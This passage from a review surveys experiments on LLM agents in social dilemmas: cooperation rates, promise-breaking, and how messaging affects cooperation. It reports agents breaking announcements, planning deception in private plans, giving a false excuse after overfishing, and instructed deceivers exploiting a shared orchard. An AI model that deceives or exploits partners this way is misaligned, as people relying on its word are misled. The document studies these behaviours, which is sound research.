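*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports more cooperative behaviour from Google's Gemini Pro. One of the games it studied was Cournot competition, a standard model in which firms each choose how much to produce. In a two-firm version, each firm earned its own output × (15 − the two firms' total output).

If both firms produce 5 units, each earns 25, and neither can earn more by changing only its own output. If both cut back to 3.75, each earns 28.1. But a firm whose rival produces 3.75 can earn 31.6 by producing 5.625, so the game is a social dilemma like the others.

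In the run that Yao and colleagues describe in most detail, both agents started with an output of 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed two rounds later, and by the fifth round both had reached 3.75. When the researchers made one agent overproduce, the other responded by raising its own output. It returned to 3.75 once its rival had cut output to 2.5. A cheated trader can similarly resume cooperation after the cheater has made amends. Near the end of the game, one agent began to produce more again, and in the last round it chose the output that was best for itself.

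The other game divided network capacity among agents in proportion to their bids, and each agent paid what it bid. If all of them halve their bids, they keep the same shares and pay half as much. Here too the agents learned to bid low, but the prompt had already explained the benefit of doing so as a "Key Insight for Collaboration". It also advised them to match low bids and punish anyone who took advantage. Agents told only to maximise their total payoff over many rounds changed their moves slowly, and agents told to consider just the current round settled at the selfish equilibrium.

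The experiment therefore shows that a model can carry out a cooperative strategy without messages once someone has suggested it, but gives little evidence that it would find one on its own. To cooperate, the agents also had to see each other's moves. In groups of more than two, they behaved erratically when they could see only the combined total, even though it was enough to calculate their payoffs. An agent cannot tell from a total which rivals defected and which cooperated in return.

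Cooperation of this kind may also hurt outsiders. When all bidders hold back, they pay the network less for the same capacity. Tewolde points out more generally that agents can cooperate with each other by colluding against someone else.

### Older and newer models

In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Fontana, Pierri and Aiello found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 rarely defected first in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. GPT-4 was harsher in experiments by Akata and colleagues, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). It responded to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game, even if its partner went back to cooperating, which is essentially the grim trigger strategy.

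Models released since CoopEval still defect in one-shot games. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) tested nine models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20. All except GPT-4o defected essentially every time in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

Most of these models switched from defecting to cooperating when told that they and their partner tended to make similar decisions. Six defected at a stated similarity of 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent. Their reasoning still centred on their own payoff, because they expected that a similar partner would probably make the same choice, so cooperating would probably lead to mutual cooperation. GPT-5.4 mini rejected this argument and defected at every level, on the grounds that its choice could not cause its partner to choose differently.

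Newer models vary much more in how often they cooperate in repeated games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with the length disclosed to the models, cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

These averages do not show how often a model defects first, because some opponents were programs that always defected. The cooperation rates in each of the ten rounds are more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time in the first round and 57 percent of the time in the last, when nobody could punish it for defecting. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round and more than half the time through round nine, but never in round ten. A trader can rely on an agent like Gemini 3 Pro only while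 more trades remain. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

Affonso found no general trend towards selfishness in newer models. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Upgrading an agent to a newer model may therefore considerably change how it treats its partners.

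GPT-5.5 was even more cooperative in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), cooperating in 95 percent of moves over five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. GLM-4.7 cooperated in 78 percent. When the researchers added agents that persistently defected, the rates fell to 83 and 65 percent, partly because these figures include the defectors' own moves.

Agents can have a perfect cooperation rate and still miss out on gains by contributing less than they could. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of Claude agents that could not communicate scored 100 percent for cooperation while contributing only 10 of their 20 tokens. Groups of Qwen agents contributed nothing.

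### Did the models only obey a selfish prompt?

Tewolde and colleagues told their models to maximise their own points, so the one-shot results could simply reflect that instruction. Wording does affect cooperation. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), four newer models produced aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Paired strategies from the same model cooperated between 0 and 41 percent of the time when both were aggressive, and between 88 and 100 percent when both were neutral.

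GPT-4o free-rode in about 80 percent of its one-shot public goods decisions in CoopEval, where it had instructions to maximise its points. It never free-rode in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, whose prompt deliberately gave no goal. The prompt may not explain the whole difference, because the second game was also repeated and allowed rewards and punishments.

But obedience to instructions cannot fully explain defection. The o1-mini agents free-rode without being told to be selfish, and o3 withheld information despite instructions to help the group. Models also respond to the rules of the game. In CoopEval, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 10 percent in a single round to 77 percent with a fixed partner, although the models' goal stayed the same.

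Selfish instructions are also worth testing because an agent that trades for someone is meant to put that person first. Tewolde argues that the designer of an open market cannot assume that every participant's agent has instructions to be kind, or that such instructions would survive pressure to earn more. Rules that work only for generous agents would fail as soon as someone deployed an agent that wasn't generous.

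This defence justifies the prompt, but it also means the results apply only to agents whose users care about nothing but the score. A real seller may also want to keep a promise, stay within the law or avoid a quarrel with a neighbour, and an agent that served that seller well would take those wishes into account. Affonso's results are more informative about agents whose users give no guidance on how to treat the other side, because the sample prompt in that study states the rules and asks for a choice without setting a goal. In that study, how often agents defected depended heavily on which company made the model.

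## Do LLM agents keep the promises they make?

LLM agents told to maximise their own payoff break about half of their public announcements when nothing enforces them. The rate depends heavily on the game. One model kept all its announcements in a game that rewarded honesty but broke most of those it made in another. Some broken announcements were not betrayals, because the agent had said it would defect and then cooperated.

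### Promises that the researchers assigned

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games with three to five players. Each model received the rules, an instruction to maximise its payout and the players' announcements. It then chose its action in private.

The researchers wrote all the announcements, including those attributed to the model being tested. A model might read "You publicly announced: catch 2 fish" when it had made no such announcement. This let them test every model in the same full set of situations.

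| Game | Each player chooses | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | A cheap or an expensive dish | Everyone splits the bill equally |
| Public goods | 0 to 5 tokens for a common pot | The pot grows by half and the players share it equally |
| Shared lake | 0 to 5 fish to catch | Players keep their catch, but all get nothing if the total exceeds three fish per player |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Whether to volunteer | A volunteer gets 0 and the others get 1; without a volunteer, everyone loses 5 |
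| El Farol bar | Whether to go to a bar | Going earns 10 if fewer than half the players go and loses 5 otherwise; staying home earns 0 |
| Weakest link | An effort from 0 to 5 | Three times the group's lowest effort, minus twice one's own |

The diner's dilemma is the game closest to the trading example. With five diners, each gets 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. If only one diner switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one, that diner gets 6.8 points and the others get 1.8 each.

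Shi and colleagues measure a player's incentive to deviate from its promise by assuming that everyone else will do what they announced. The incentive is the best payoff the player could then get minus the payoff from keeping its promise. If all five diners have announced the cheap dish, the incentive is 6.8 − 3 = 3.8. If two traders have both promised to deliver, it is 3 − 2 = 1. In the weakest-link game, it is 0 if everyone has announced full effort, because a player who reduces its effort lowers its payoff from 5 to 4 or less.

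They sort broken promises into four classes by their effect on the player and the group:

- A win-win breach benefits the player without hurting the group.
- A selfish breach benefits the player and hurts the group.
- An altruistic breach helps the group but brings the player no gain.
- A sabotaging breach benefits neither.

Suppose three players share the lake, which can support a total catch of nine. The model has announced 2 fish and the others 4 each, so the lake will collapse if they all keep their word. If the model catches 1 fish instead, it saves the lake and earns 1 point, which makes the breach win-win. If it catches none, it also saves the lake but earns nothing, which makes the breach altruistic. Both would count as failures if players were scored only on whether they keep their word.

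### How often the models deviated

On average, the models deviated from the assigned announcement in 56.6 percent of situations. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, at 29.4 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash the highest, at 68.2 percent. Group size had almost no effect on the rate of deviation.

A model that ignored its own announcement would still match it by chance in half of the two-action situations and a sixth of the six-action ones. Over the six games, it would deviate 66.7 percent of the time, which is exactly GPT-5-mini's rate. The average model's rate was only ten points lower, so assigned promises had little effect on what most models did.

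When each type of breach was available, the models took win-win breaches 72.9 percent of the time, selfish ones 38.4 percent, altruistic ones 27.7 percent, and sabotaging ones 19.3 percent. Most models were therefore more willing to break a promise when nobody else would suffer.

Results from the diner's dilemma are less reassuring, because an agent there can gain from breaking a promise only by acting selfishly. Five of the nine models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B) broke every promise to order the cheap dish. Llama 3.3 usually kept its promises to order the cheap dish and broke every promise to order the expensive one, which lowered its own payoff. Qwen3-30B kept every promise in the public goods game, although it would have gained by breaking any promise to contribute.

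### What the models wrote about it

The researchers also asked the agents to explain each choice briefly and had GPT-5.1 grade the explanations behind 20,428 breaches. In 54 percent of the breaches, the agent did not acknowledge departing from its announcement. In another 30 percent, it acknowledged the departure only in neutral terms such as "reconsidering". In the remaining 16 percent, it called the departure a lie or a broken promise, or reasoned about it strategically, for example by noting that others might deviate too.

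In one case, GPT-5-nano announced a catch of 1 fish but took 5, explaining only that the lake would survive and that 5 was the most it could catch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more open in a similar case, acknowledging that it had announced 0 and writing that there was "no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules".

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of this promise-breaking looks like models pursuing points without reflection, not deliberate deception. The two smallest OpenAI models contribute much of that result. GPT-5-nano failed to acknowledge the change in 89 percent of its breaches and GPT-5-mini in 85 percent, compared with 29 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21 percent for Qwen3-235B. A model asked for a brief explanation may also omit something it considered.

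Another problem is that the models were assigned these promises. Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break its own as well. But a model that chooses its own words can avoid breaking its promise by announcing what it already plans to do, so results from assigned promises could overstate how often agents would mislead each other.

### Promises that the agents chose

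In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents write their own announcements in the same six games. Five agents played together for ten rounds. At the start of each round, every agent wrote a private plan of what it would do and say. The agents then made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, before choosing their actions in private. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5.

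The researchers ran each game 20 times with five copies of the same model. The table shows how often agents acted against their announcements and, in brackets, the share of those breaches that already appeared in the agent's private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| Public goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
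| Shared lake | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| El Farol bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Weakest link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

GPT-5.2 ranged from 15.3 percent in the weakest-link game to 96.7 percent in the diner's dilemma, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 61.9 percent. A single honesty score for either model would be a poor guide to how it behaves in a particular game.

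All three models were at or near their most honest in the weakest-link game, where a promise of full effort is self-committing, meaning that if listeners believe the promise, the speaker has an incentive to keep it. The Claude agents promised full effort and made it in every round, and each earned the maximum of 5 points.

A breach counts as planned if the agent's announcement differed from the action in its private plan. Across all 18 combinations, about 79 percent of breaches were planned. Agents broke about 90 percent of the announcements that differed from their plans and about 17 percent of those that matched.

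Unplanned breaches were most common where an agent's best choice depended on what it had just heard. In the volunteer's dilemma, for example, an agent that has offered to volunteer gains a point by backing out if another agent will volunteer instead. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's breaches in that game were unplanned. These are still broken promises, but the agent may have intended to keep them when it made them.

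### Honesty over ten rounds

Shi and colleagues describe four patterns in breach rates over time. In some groups the rate stayed high throughout. GPT-5.2's rate in the diner's dilemma, for example, never fell below 90 percent. In other groups the rate dropped quickly. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of the diner's dilemma and only 6 percent in the second, though the rate later rose to between 12 and 28 percent.

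In other cases, agents became honest more slowly. Claude's breach rate in the lake game fell from 95 to 41 percent over the ten rounds, and Llama's in the weakest-link game fell from 72 to 10 percent. But GPT-5.2's breach rate in the volunteer's dilemma rose from 10 percent in the first round to 33 percent in the last. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model learned to leave the volunteering to others.

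The prompts may explain the sharp drops after the first round. The published prompts do not mention a second round until the first is over, so the agents began with no stated reason to protect their reputations. They learned that the game would continue at the same time as they learned that the others had lied, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two discoveries.

Agents that were more honest did not necessarily cooperate more. After the first round of the diner's dilemma, the Claude agents no longer pretended that they would order the cheap dish, but they still almost always ordered the expensive one and earned 2 points each. Honesty and cooperation were also only loosely connected in the public goods game. Each agent could contribute up to 5 tokens, and the contributions below are calculated from the average payoffs.

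| Model | Broken announcements, first → last round | Average contribution, first → last round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% → 5% | 0.2 → 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% → 8% | 0.0 → 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% → 90% | 2.0 → 0.4 |

The GPT-5.2 and Claude agents both became honest, but only the Claude agents began to contribute. The Llama agents contributed the most in the first round, when they broke 89 percent of their announcements. Honest defection is still useful to a trader, who can avoid making a good for a partner that admits it will not deliver.

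### Breaking a promise by cooperating

The clearest case of agents breaking their promises by cooperating came from the diner's dilemma. GPT-5.2 agents broke their promises 96.7 percent of the time in that game, and Llama agents 98.4 percent. The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2 points each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, which earned them 2.99 points each, close to the highest payoff all five could earn at once.

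Counting only broken announcements would make these groups look equally bad, even though the GPT group almost always defected and the Llama group almost always cooperated. Shi and colleagues do not explain why Llama announced the opposite of what it did, although the older Llama 3.3 had also ordered the cheap dish after being assigned a promise to order the expensive one.

The Llama agents did not seem to value the pleasant surprise. They gave each other an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5, because the scale measured whether a player did what it said it would, not whether it was good to deal with.

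Announcing one thing and doing another did not always help the group. In the El Farol game, the Llama agents said they would go to the bar but all stayed home, earning almost nothing, when two of the five could have gone and earned 10 each.

### When agents run on different models

Traders in an open market may run on models from different companies. Shi and colleagues tested such a mix by placing one or two agents in a group that otherwise ran on another model. These are the average payoffs per round in the diner's dilemma when a lone agent announced first.

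| Lone agent | Other four agents | Lone agent's payoff | Payoff of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |

The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. The lone Llama agent did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, earning 0.23 points among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

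Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to differences in how models interpret announcements. Llama, they say, treats a promise to order the cheap dish as binding and orders the cheap dish in return, while GPT and Claude treat the same promise as non-binding and order the expensive dish whatever anyone announces. Llama then pays part of the others' bill, and hearing more announcements does not protect it because it believes those too.

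The figures support only part of this explanation. The payoffs imply that the GPT and Claude agents almost always ordered the expensive dish, while the lone Llama agent ordered the cheap one in about 31 percent of rounds with GPT and 52 percent with Claude. But 79 percent of the GPT agents' announcements were deceptive, compared with only 14 percent of the Claude agents'. Llama ordered the cheap dish more often, and lost more, with the Claude agents, even though they mostly admitted they would order the expensive one.

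Llama also ordered the cheap dish in its own groups after hearing the others announce the expensive one. It may have been more inclined to cooperate than GPT and Claude, whatever they announced. The researchers could have distinguished this from misplaced trust by changing only the other agents' announcements and keeping their actions the same.

The outcome also depended on the exact mix of models. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 points each, 2.85 more than the GPT agents. The paper does not explain this reversal, which suggests that results from one mixed group may not predict those in another.

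Neither Claude nor GPT gained an advantage when they played each other. In the first round, both announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one about 90 percent of the time. By the fourth round, both were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. Their trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, although their payoffs stayed at 2 points.

An agent can earn more than others without exploiting them. In the El Farol game, a lone Claude agent earned 7.40 points per round while four Llama agents earned almost nothing. The Llama agents stayed home, so Claude took nothing from them by going to the bar.

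### What a written plan reveals about intent

A private plan is better evidence of intent than an explanation written after the choice, because the agent writes it before making its announcement. But the plans may also have influenced what the agents did. The researchers showed each agent its plan again when it made its announcement and when it chose its action, so an agent that had planned to order the expensive dish may have done so because it was reminded of the plan.

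Shi and colleagues accordingly describe their measure as self-reported premeditation and warn that the text may not reflect the process that produced the choice. *Social Priors* (2026) gives a similar warning about a case in which an antisocial agent called Luke shared a lake with four others, who had agreed on a limit of 15 tons each. In its private response, Luke acknowledged that taking 25 tons would break the agreement and described hiding its aim. When another agent challenged it, Luke replied that it had tried to stay within 15.

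The prompt for that reply contained both the limit and a record that Luke had wanted 25 tons, so missing information cannot explain the false excuse. The paper treats the exchange as evidence that a public statement contradicted a written plan, and does not infer a hidden mental state.

Some mismatches between what agents say and what they do may come from confusion about what the options mean. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes a game in which option A was defection and option B was cooperation. In one exchange, Claude proposed that both players choose B, then defected while its partner cooperated. In another, Claude described both players choosing A as cooperation. A partner reading that message could not tell whether Claude was being deceptive or had confused the options.

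The rules about communication also affect which kind of deception researchers see. Both promise experiments required every agent to make an announcement, so no agent could hide its intentions by keeping quiet. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed that requirement. Their GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources in a simulation and wrote whatever messages they liked, and the prompts didn't mention deception or strategy.

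Agents with competing goals still planned most of their deception, but in 61 to 93 percent of the rounds with planned deception, agents withheld information and sent no deceptive message. Agents with aligned goals sent a higher share of deceptive messages than competing agents did, 29 percent compared with 22 percent. The gap was much wider per opportunity to deceive, because the competing agents talked less and hoarded resources. The planned false promises in *When Agents Lie* may therefore result partly from the requirement to announce. In a market, a seller might conceal a problem by never mentioning it.

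### Deciding whether to believe an offer

A trader can start with the incentive measure that Shi and colleagues use, which is what the other side would gain by breaking its promise. If it would gain nothing, the trader has good reason to believe the promise, but otherwise the trader needs evidence beyond the promise itself.

Suppose the trader must deliver first and gains on average only if its partner is more than one-third likely to deliver in return. Before any message, the trader estimates this chance at 30 percent. If reliable partners and cheats all promise to deliver, a promise leaves the estimate at 30 percent and the trader should refuse. If reliable partners promise 90 percent of the time and cheats only 60 percent, a promise raises the estimate to 39 percent and the trader should accept.

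However, a cheat has no reason to promise less often, so a record of past deliveries is probably more useful. The record should come from similar deals, since the Claude agents that kept every promise about effort broke most of their promises in the volunteer's dilemma. It should also show what the partner did, not just whether it told the truth. An agent that had compared the Llama diners' announcements with their orders could have predicted nearly every cheap dish, even though almost every announcement was false.

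A payoff gap as lasting as Llama's is less likely between traders. The lone Llama agent had to split the bill every round, but a trader can refuse to deal again with a partner that cheated it.

Someone may talk an agent out of a promise it intends to keep. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), larger models and models that reason before answering dropped promises when anyone directly told them to, so a rival could cancel a delivery owed to somebody else. Smaller models made the opposite mistake and kept promises even after the party they owed had released them. The paper recommends giving agents a rule about who may release a promise, and says an agent can track its open promises in its own ledger.

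## When does talk raise cooperation, and when does it help a cheat?

Talk works best when agents want the same outcome and only have to agree on it. It often raises cooperation in repeated social dilemmas too, partly by helping agents recover from accidental defections. But if a group cannot exclude anyone from a shared resource, an agent that lies about doing its part can earn almost twice as much when agents can exchange messages as when they can't.

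The evidence comes mainly from experiments that run the same game with and without messages, a comparison that Ng and Shen did not make.

### When nobody gains by cheating

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four agents play a stag hunt and told them to maximise their own scores. If all four hunted stag, each earned 10 points. If anyone hunted hares instead, the hare hunters got 3 points each and the stag hunters got nothing. In one version, each agent could broadcast one word before choosing.

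When the four agents ran on four different models, they hunted stag 48.3 percent of the time with the broadcast and never without it. They soon settled on the word "stag", which made up 73 percent of the messages in cooperative rounds. Words that did not name an action, such as "together", worked less well.

An agent should hunt stag only if it thinks there is at least a 30 percent chance that all three others will. If it treats their choices as independent, that means each must be about 67 percent likely to join in. A one-word message from each of the others can give it that confidence. It has little reason to doubt them, because an agent that plans to hunt hares gets 3 points whatever the others do and so gains nothing by luring them after the stag. In Aumann's objection, by contrast, the two hunters did have a reason to mislead each other.

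Madmoun and Lahlou also tested groups of two pairs, with each pair from one model family. The broadcast barely changed their cooperation rate, from 52.2 to 50.0 percent, but their average score rose from 17.9 to 30.0 points and did not vary between games. The researchers call this perfect coordination. Over the three rounds in the paper's game rules, 30 points would mean that everyone hunted stag every time, but then the cooperation rate should be 100 percent, not 50. The researchers may have counted each broadcast as a non-cooperative action, which would halve the rate. If so, the true rate for the groups of four different models was about 97 percent.

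Talk can make some pairs of agents less cooperative. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) tested GPT-4o agents with cooperative or selfish personalities. When a cooperative agent played a selfish one in a one-shot stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated less if they could exchange ordinary sentences. Messages can reassure an agent about its partner, but they can also reveal that the partner is unreliable.

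Madmoun and Lahlou ran a second game in which incentives mattered. Four agents each received 20 tokens per round and could put some into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied and divided equally among all four. Agents could also pay a token to take three from another agent. When the multiplier was 4, each contributed token returned one token to its contributor, so agents gained nothing by free-riding. Messages raised contributions from 55 to 100 percent.

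When the multiplier was 1.6, contributors got back only 0.4 tokens for each token they put in, which made the game a social dilemma. Messages still raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent, but average payoffs reportedly fell from 184 to 128 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

That fall in payoffs may not be real. At the higher multiplier, full contribution should have earned each agent 80 tokens per round, or 800 over the ten rounds the paper describes. The reported payoff was 480, exactly what an agent would earn in six rounds. If the groups with messages played only six rounds, they earned more per round than the silent groups even at the lower multiplier, about 21 tokens compared with 18. The rise in contributions is a more reliable result because it does not depend on the number of rounds.

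### Steadier play is not always more cooperative

In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026), four small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma without being told when it would end. In one version, each agent sent its partner a sentence before every move.

To test how predictable the agents were, the researchers averaged each model's cooperation in every round, drew a smooth curve through the averages and measured how far the averages were from it. They repeated this for six descriptions of the game, such as a business deal or a problem between countries. Messages made play significantly steadier in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and description, and never made it significantly less steady.

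Agents that defected in every round would also score as perfectly steady on this measure. The paper's main results are about steadiness, not cooperation rates, so they cannot show whether messages made the agents cooperate more.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) does answer that question, with a larger experiment. The same four models played four games, and the researchers counted how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Messages cut the rate of change from 63.8 to 18.9 percent. Constant defection again counts as stable by this measure, but the supplement also gives cooperation rates.

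| Game | Best reply to a partner who cooperates | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 58.6% | 82.1% |
| Snowdrift | Defect | 61.6% | 84.4% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperate | 70.6% | 89.1% |
| Harmony | Cooperate | 70.5% | 89.9% |

In the snowdrift game, an agent does better to defect if the other agent cooperates, and to cooperate if the other defects. In the harmony game, it does better to cooperate in both cases.

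Messages therefore made play more cooperative as well as steadier. But cooperation rose almost as much in harmony (19 points) as in the prisoner's dilemma (23 points). In harmony, cooperating is always an agent's best choice, so it needs no promise from its partner. Most of the improvement probably came from correcting confused play rather than from overcoming the temptation to defect.

Without messages, two of the models played in a way that made little sense. In harmony, 99 percent of Qwen agents and 88 percent of Granite agents changed their action every round, and most did the same in the prisoner's dilemma. Once they could exchange messages, they mostly stopped alternating and cooperated. The other two models, Falcon and Gemma, played more sensibly from the start, so they are a better guide to what talk adds. With messages, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 70 to 80 percent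 for Falcon and from 72 to 82 percent for Gemma.

Qwen responded to what its partner wrote, but extra text alone accounted for part of the improvement. Lorè and colleagues replayed Qwen's decisions after replacing its partner's message with unrelated sentences such as "The sky is blue." This reduced the expected rate of switching by 7 points compared with no message, while the real message reduced it by 13. When they labelled the unrelated text as a message from the partner, however, switching rose by 8 points.

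Lore and Heydari also put 50 agents in a network, where each could choose a different action for every neighbour but had to send them all the same message. They tried random networks, networks with a few highly connected agents, and networks with a dense core and a sparse edge. Full sentences made play significantly steadier in 4 of the 12 combinations of model and network, and less steady in none. The largest gain was only 0.015, whereas Qwen had improved by 0.32 on the same scale when agents played in pairs.

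One-word messages made play steadier in two of the combinations and less steady in three. The researchers suggest that one word carried too little information for agents to agree on what it meant. In the four-player stag hunt, one word was enough because every agent needed to take the same action. But an agent in a network may want to cooperate with one neighbour and punish another, which a one-word broadcast cannot express.

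### Recovering from a mistake

Talk can do more for cooperation when agents sometimes defect by accident. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested pairs of agents running on Google's Gemma-3-12B in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma in which software reversed each chosen move with a probability of 10 percent. The agents knew that unintended moves could happen but could not tell which of their partner's moves were accidents.

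At that rate, at least one of the two moves goes wrong in 19 percent of rounds. Suppose both agents play tit-for-tat, each copying the other's last move. If A defects by accident in round 5, B defects in round 6, while A goes back to cooperating. In round 7, B cooperates and A retaliates for round 6. They keep taking turns defecting until another accident either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting.

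Something similar happened in a silent game. One agent defected in round 6 to test its partner, and the two then retaliated out of step with each other. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end.

In a game with messages, another pair both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One of them then wrote, "I hope we can both cooperate moving forward". Both cooperated in round 18 and mostly kept doing so for the rest of the game. Agents wrote these messages after choosing a move, and their partners read them before choosing their next move, so a message could explain a defection and propose what to do next.

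After a round in which both agents had defected, an agent told only to maximise its own payoff returned to cooperation 9 percent of the time without messages and 22 percent of the time with them. At those rates, an agent would take an average of about 11 rounds to try cooperating again without messages and between four and five with them, which is a large difference in a 30-round game.

Agents that forgive would be exploited if every cheat could obtain forgiveness by calling a defection an accident. Agents that the researchers had told to deceive their partners defected 84 percent of the time after signaling that they would cooperate, compared with 1.1 percent for ordinary self-interested agents. The ordinary agents' rate is far below the rates in the promise experiments described earlier, possibly because these agents expected to meet their partners again and had a reason to stay credible.

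Partners could learn to tell self-interested agents from deceivers, because a self-interested agent's message removed about half of the uncertainty about its next move, while a deceiver's removed almost none. Deceivers and their partners tended to end up in mutual defection. A deceiver averaged 1.69 points per round against a self-interested agent, more than its partner's 1.55 but well below the 2.33 that self-interested agents each earned when paired with each other.

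Tirapongprasert and colleagues also calculated how a population that included agents told to be benevolent would change if higher-earning types became more common over time. With messages, deceivers died out, and the benevolent agents took over in 70 percent of the calculations based on resampled results. Without messages, deceivers survived in 26 percent of the calculations. These results come from one fairly small model, and the deceivers were instructed to lie rather than discovering that lying was profitable.

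### Promises to a whole group

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues published GovSim, a simulation in which LLM agents share a natural resource and have to avoid exhausting it. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* reports that they found communication critical to sustaining the resource. The models of that period are now badly out of date, but experiments with later ones suggest the same.

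In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, five copies of a model played a public goods game for 20 rounds. An agent got back only 0.32 tokens for each one it contributed, so it earned more in any single round by free-riding. The researchers varied whether the agents could send public messages, private ones, both or neither.

Agents contributed something 59 percent of the time in silence and 92 percent of the time with public messages. Adding private messages made no further difference. The Claude agents described earlier gave half of their 20 tokens in silence and all of them when they could talk publicly. Grok 3 agents contributed 4.5 percent of the time in silence and 95 percent of the time with both kinds of message. Qwen agents reached only 62 percent and often gave less than they had promised.

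Some of the gain from public talk may be due to chance. Silent groups of Gemini agents contributed 55.5 percent of the time in this experiment but 96 percent of the time in another with the same rules. Across all six models, though, silent groups in the second experiment averaged 63 percent, still well below the groups that talked publicly.

Private messages alone raised the average only to 70 percent, and Gemini's rate fell to 31.5 percent. The paper suggests that private channels encouraged side deals, while public statements created a norm that agents then followed. A public promise also lets everyone know what to expect from the speaker. An agent that hears privately from one member of its group still doesn't know what to expect from the other three.

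Talkative groups could also influence an agent that would otherwise contribute nothing. When four Claude agents played with one Qwen agent, the agents contributed something 99.5 percent of the time over all 20 rounds, even though they couldn't punish each other. In mixed groups containing both Qwen and Grok, those two drifted towards contributing nothing by the end.

### How talk helped a liar in a shared orchard

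Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran a harder test, which included a determined deceiver. Four agents managed a shared supply of apples, and each round an agent could harvest or clean. The harvesters divided the apples equally, and the cleaners got nothing. Waste built up by 8 units per round and each cleaner removed 4, so the group needed about two cleaners to keep up. Once the waste passed a certain level, the supply of apples began to shrink.

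The table shows average payoffs per round when one agent had instructions to deceive the others.

| Other three agents | Messages | Deceiver | Each of the others | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | No | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| Benevolent | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |
| Self-interested | No | 3.92 | 2.03 | 10.01 |
| Self-interested | Yes | 7.87 | 1.21 | 11.50 |

Messages raised cooperation and the group's total, but left everyone except the deceiver worse off. The other agents cleaned in 62 to 63 percent of rounds without messages and in 71 to 78 percent with them. Their extra cleaning produced more apples, but the deceiver took more than the increase. It had promised to clean in 43 percent of the rounds in which it harvested.

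Judged only by how often agents cooperated, this would have looked like a success for communication. By contrast, in groups that mixed benevolent and self-interested agents, with no deceiver, messages lowered the group's total. For example, it fell from 9.38 to 8.38 in groups with one benevolent agent and three self-interested ones. The agents in these mixed groups cleaned more than they needed to and left apples unharvested.

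### Why refusing one partner matters

The same model's deceivers did poorly in the prisoner's dilemma, which was played in pairs, and very well in the orchard. Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute the difference to whether victims could withhold cooperation from the deceiver alone. An agent that stops cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma hurts only the partner that cheated it, while an agent that stops cleaning in the orchard hurts everyone.

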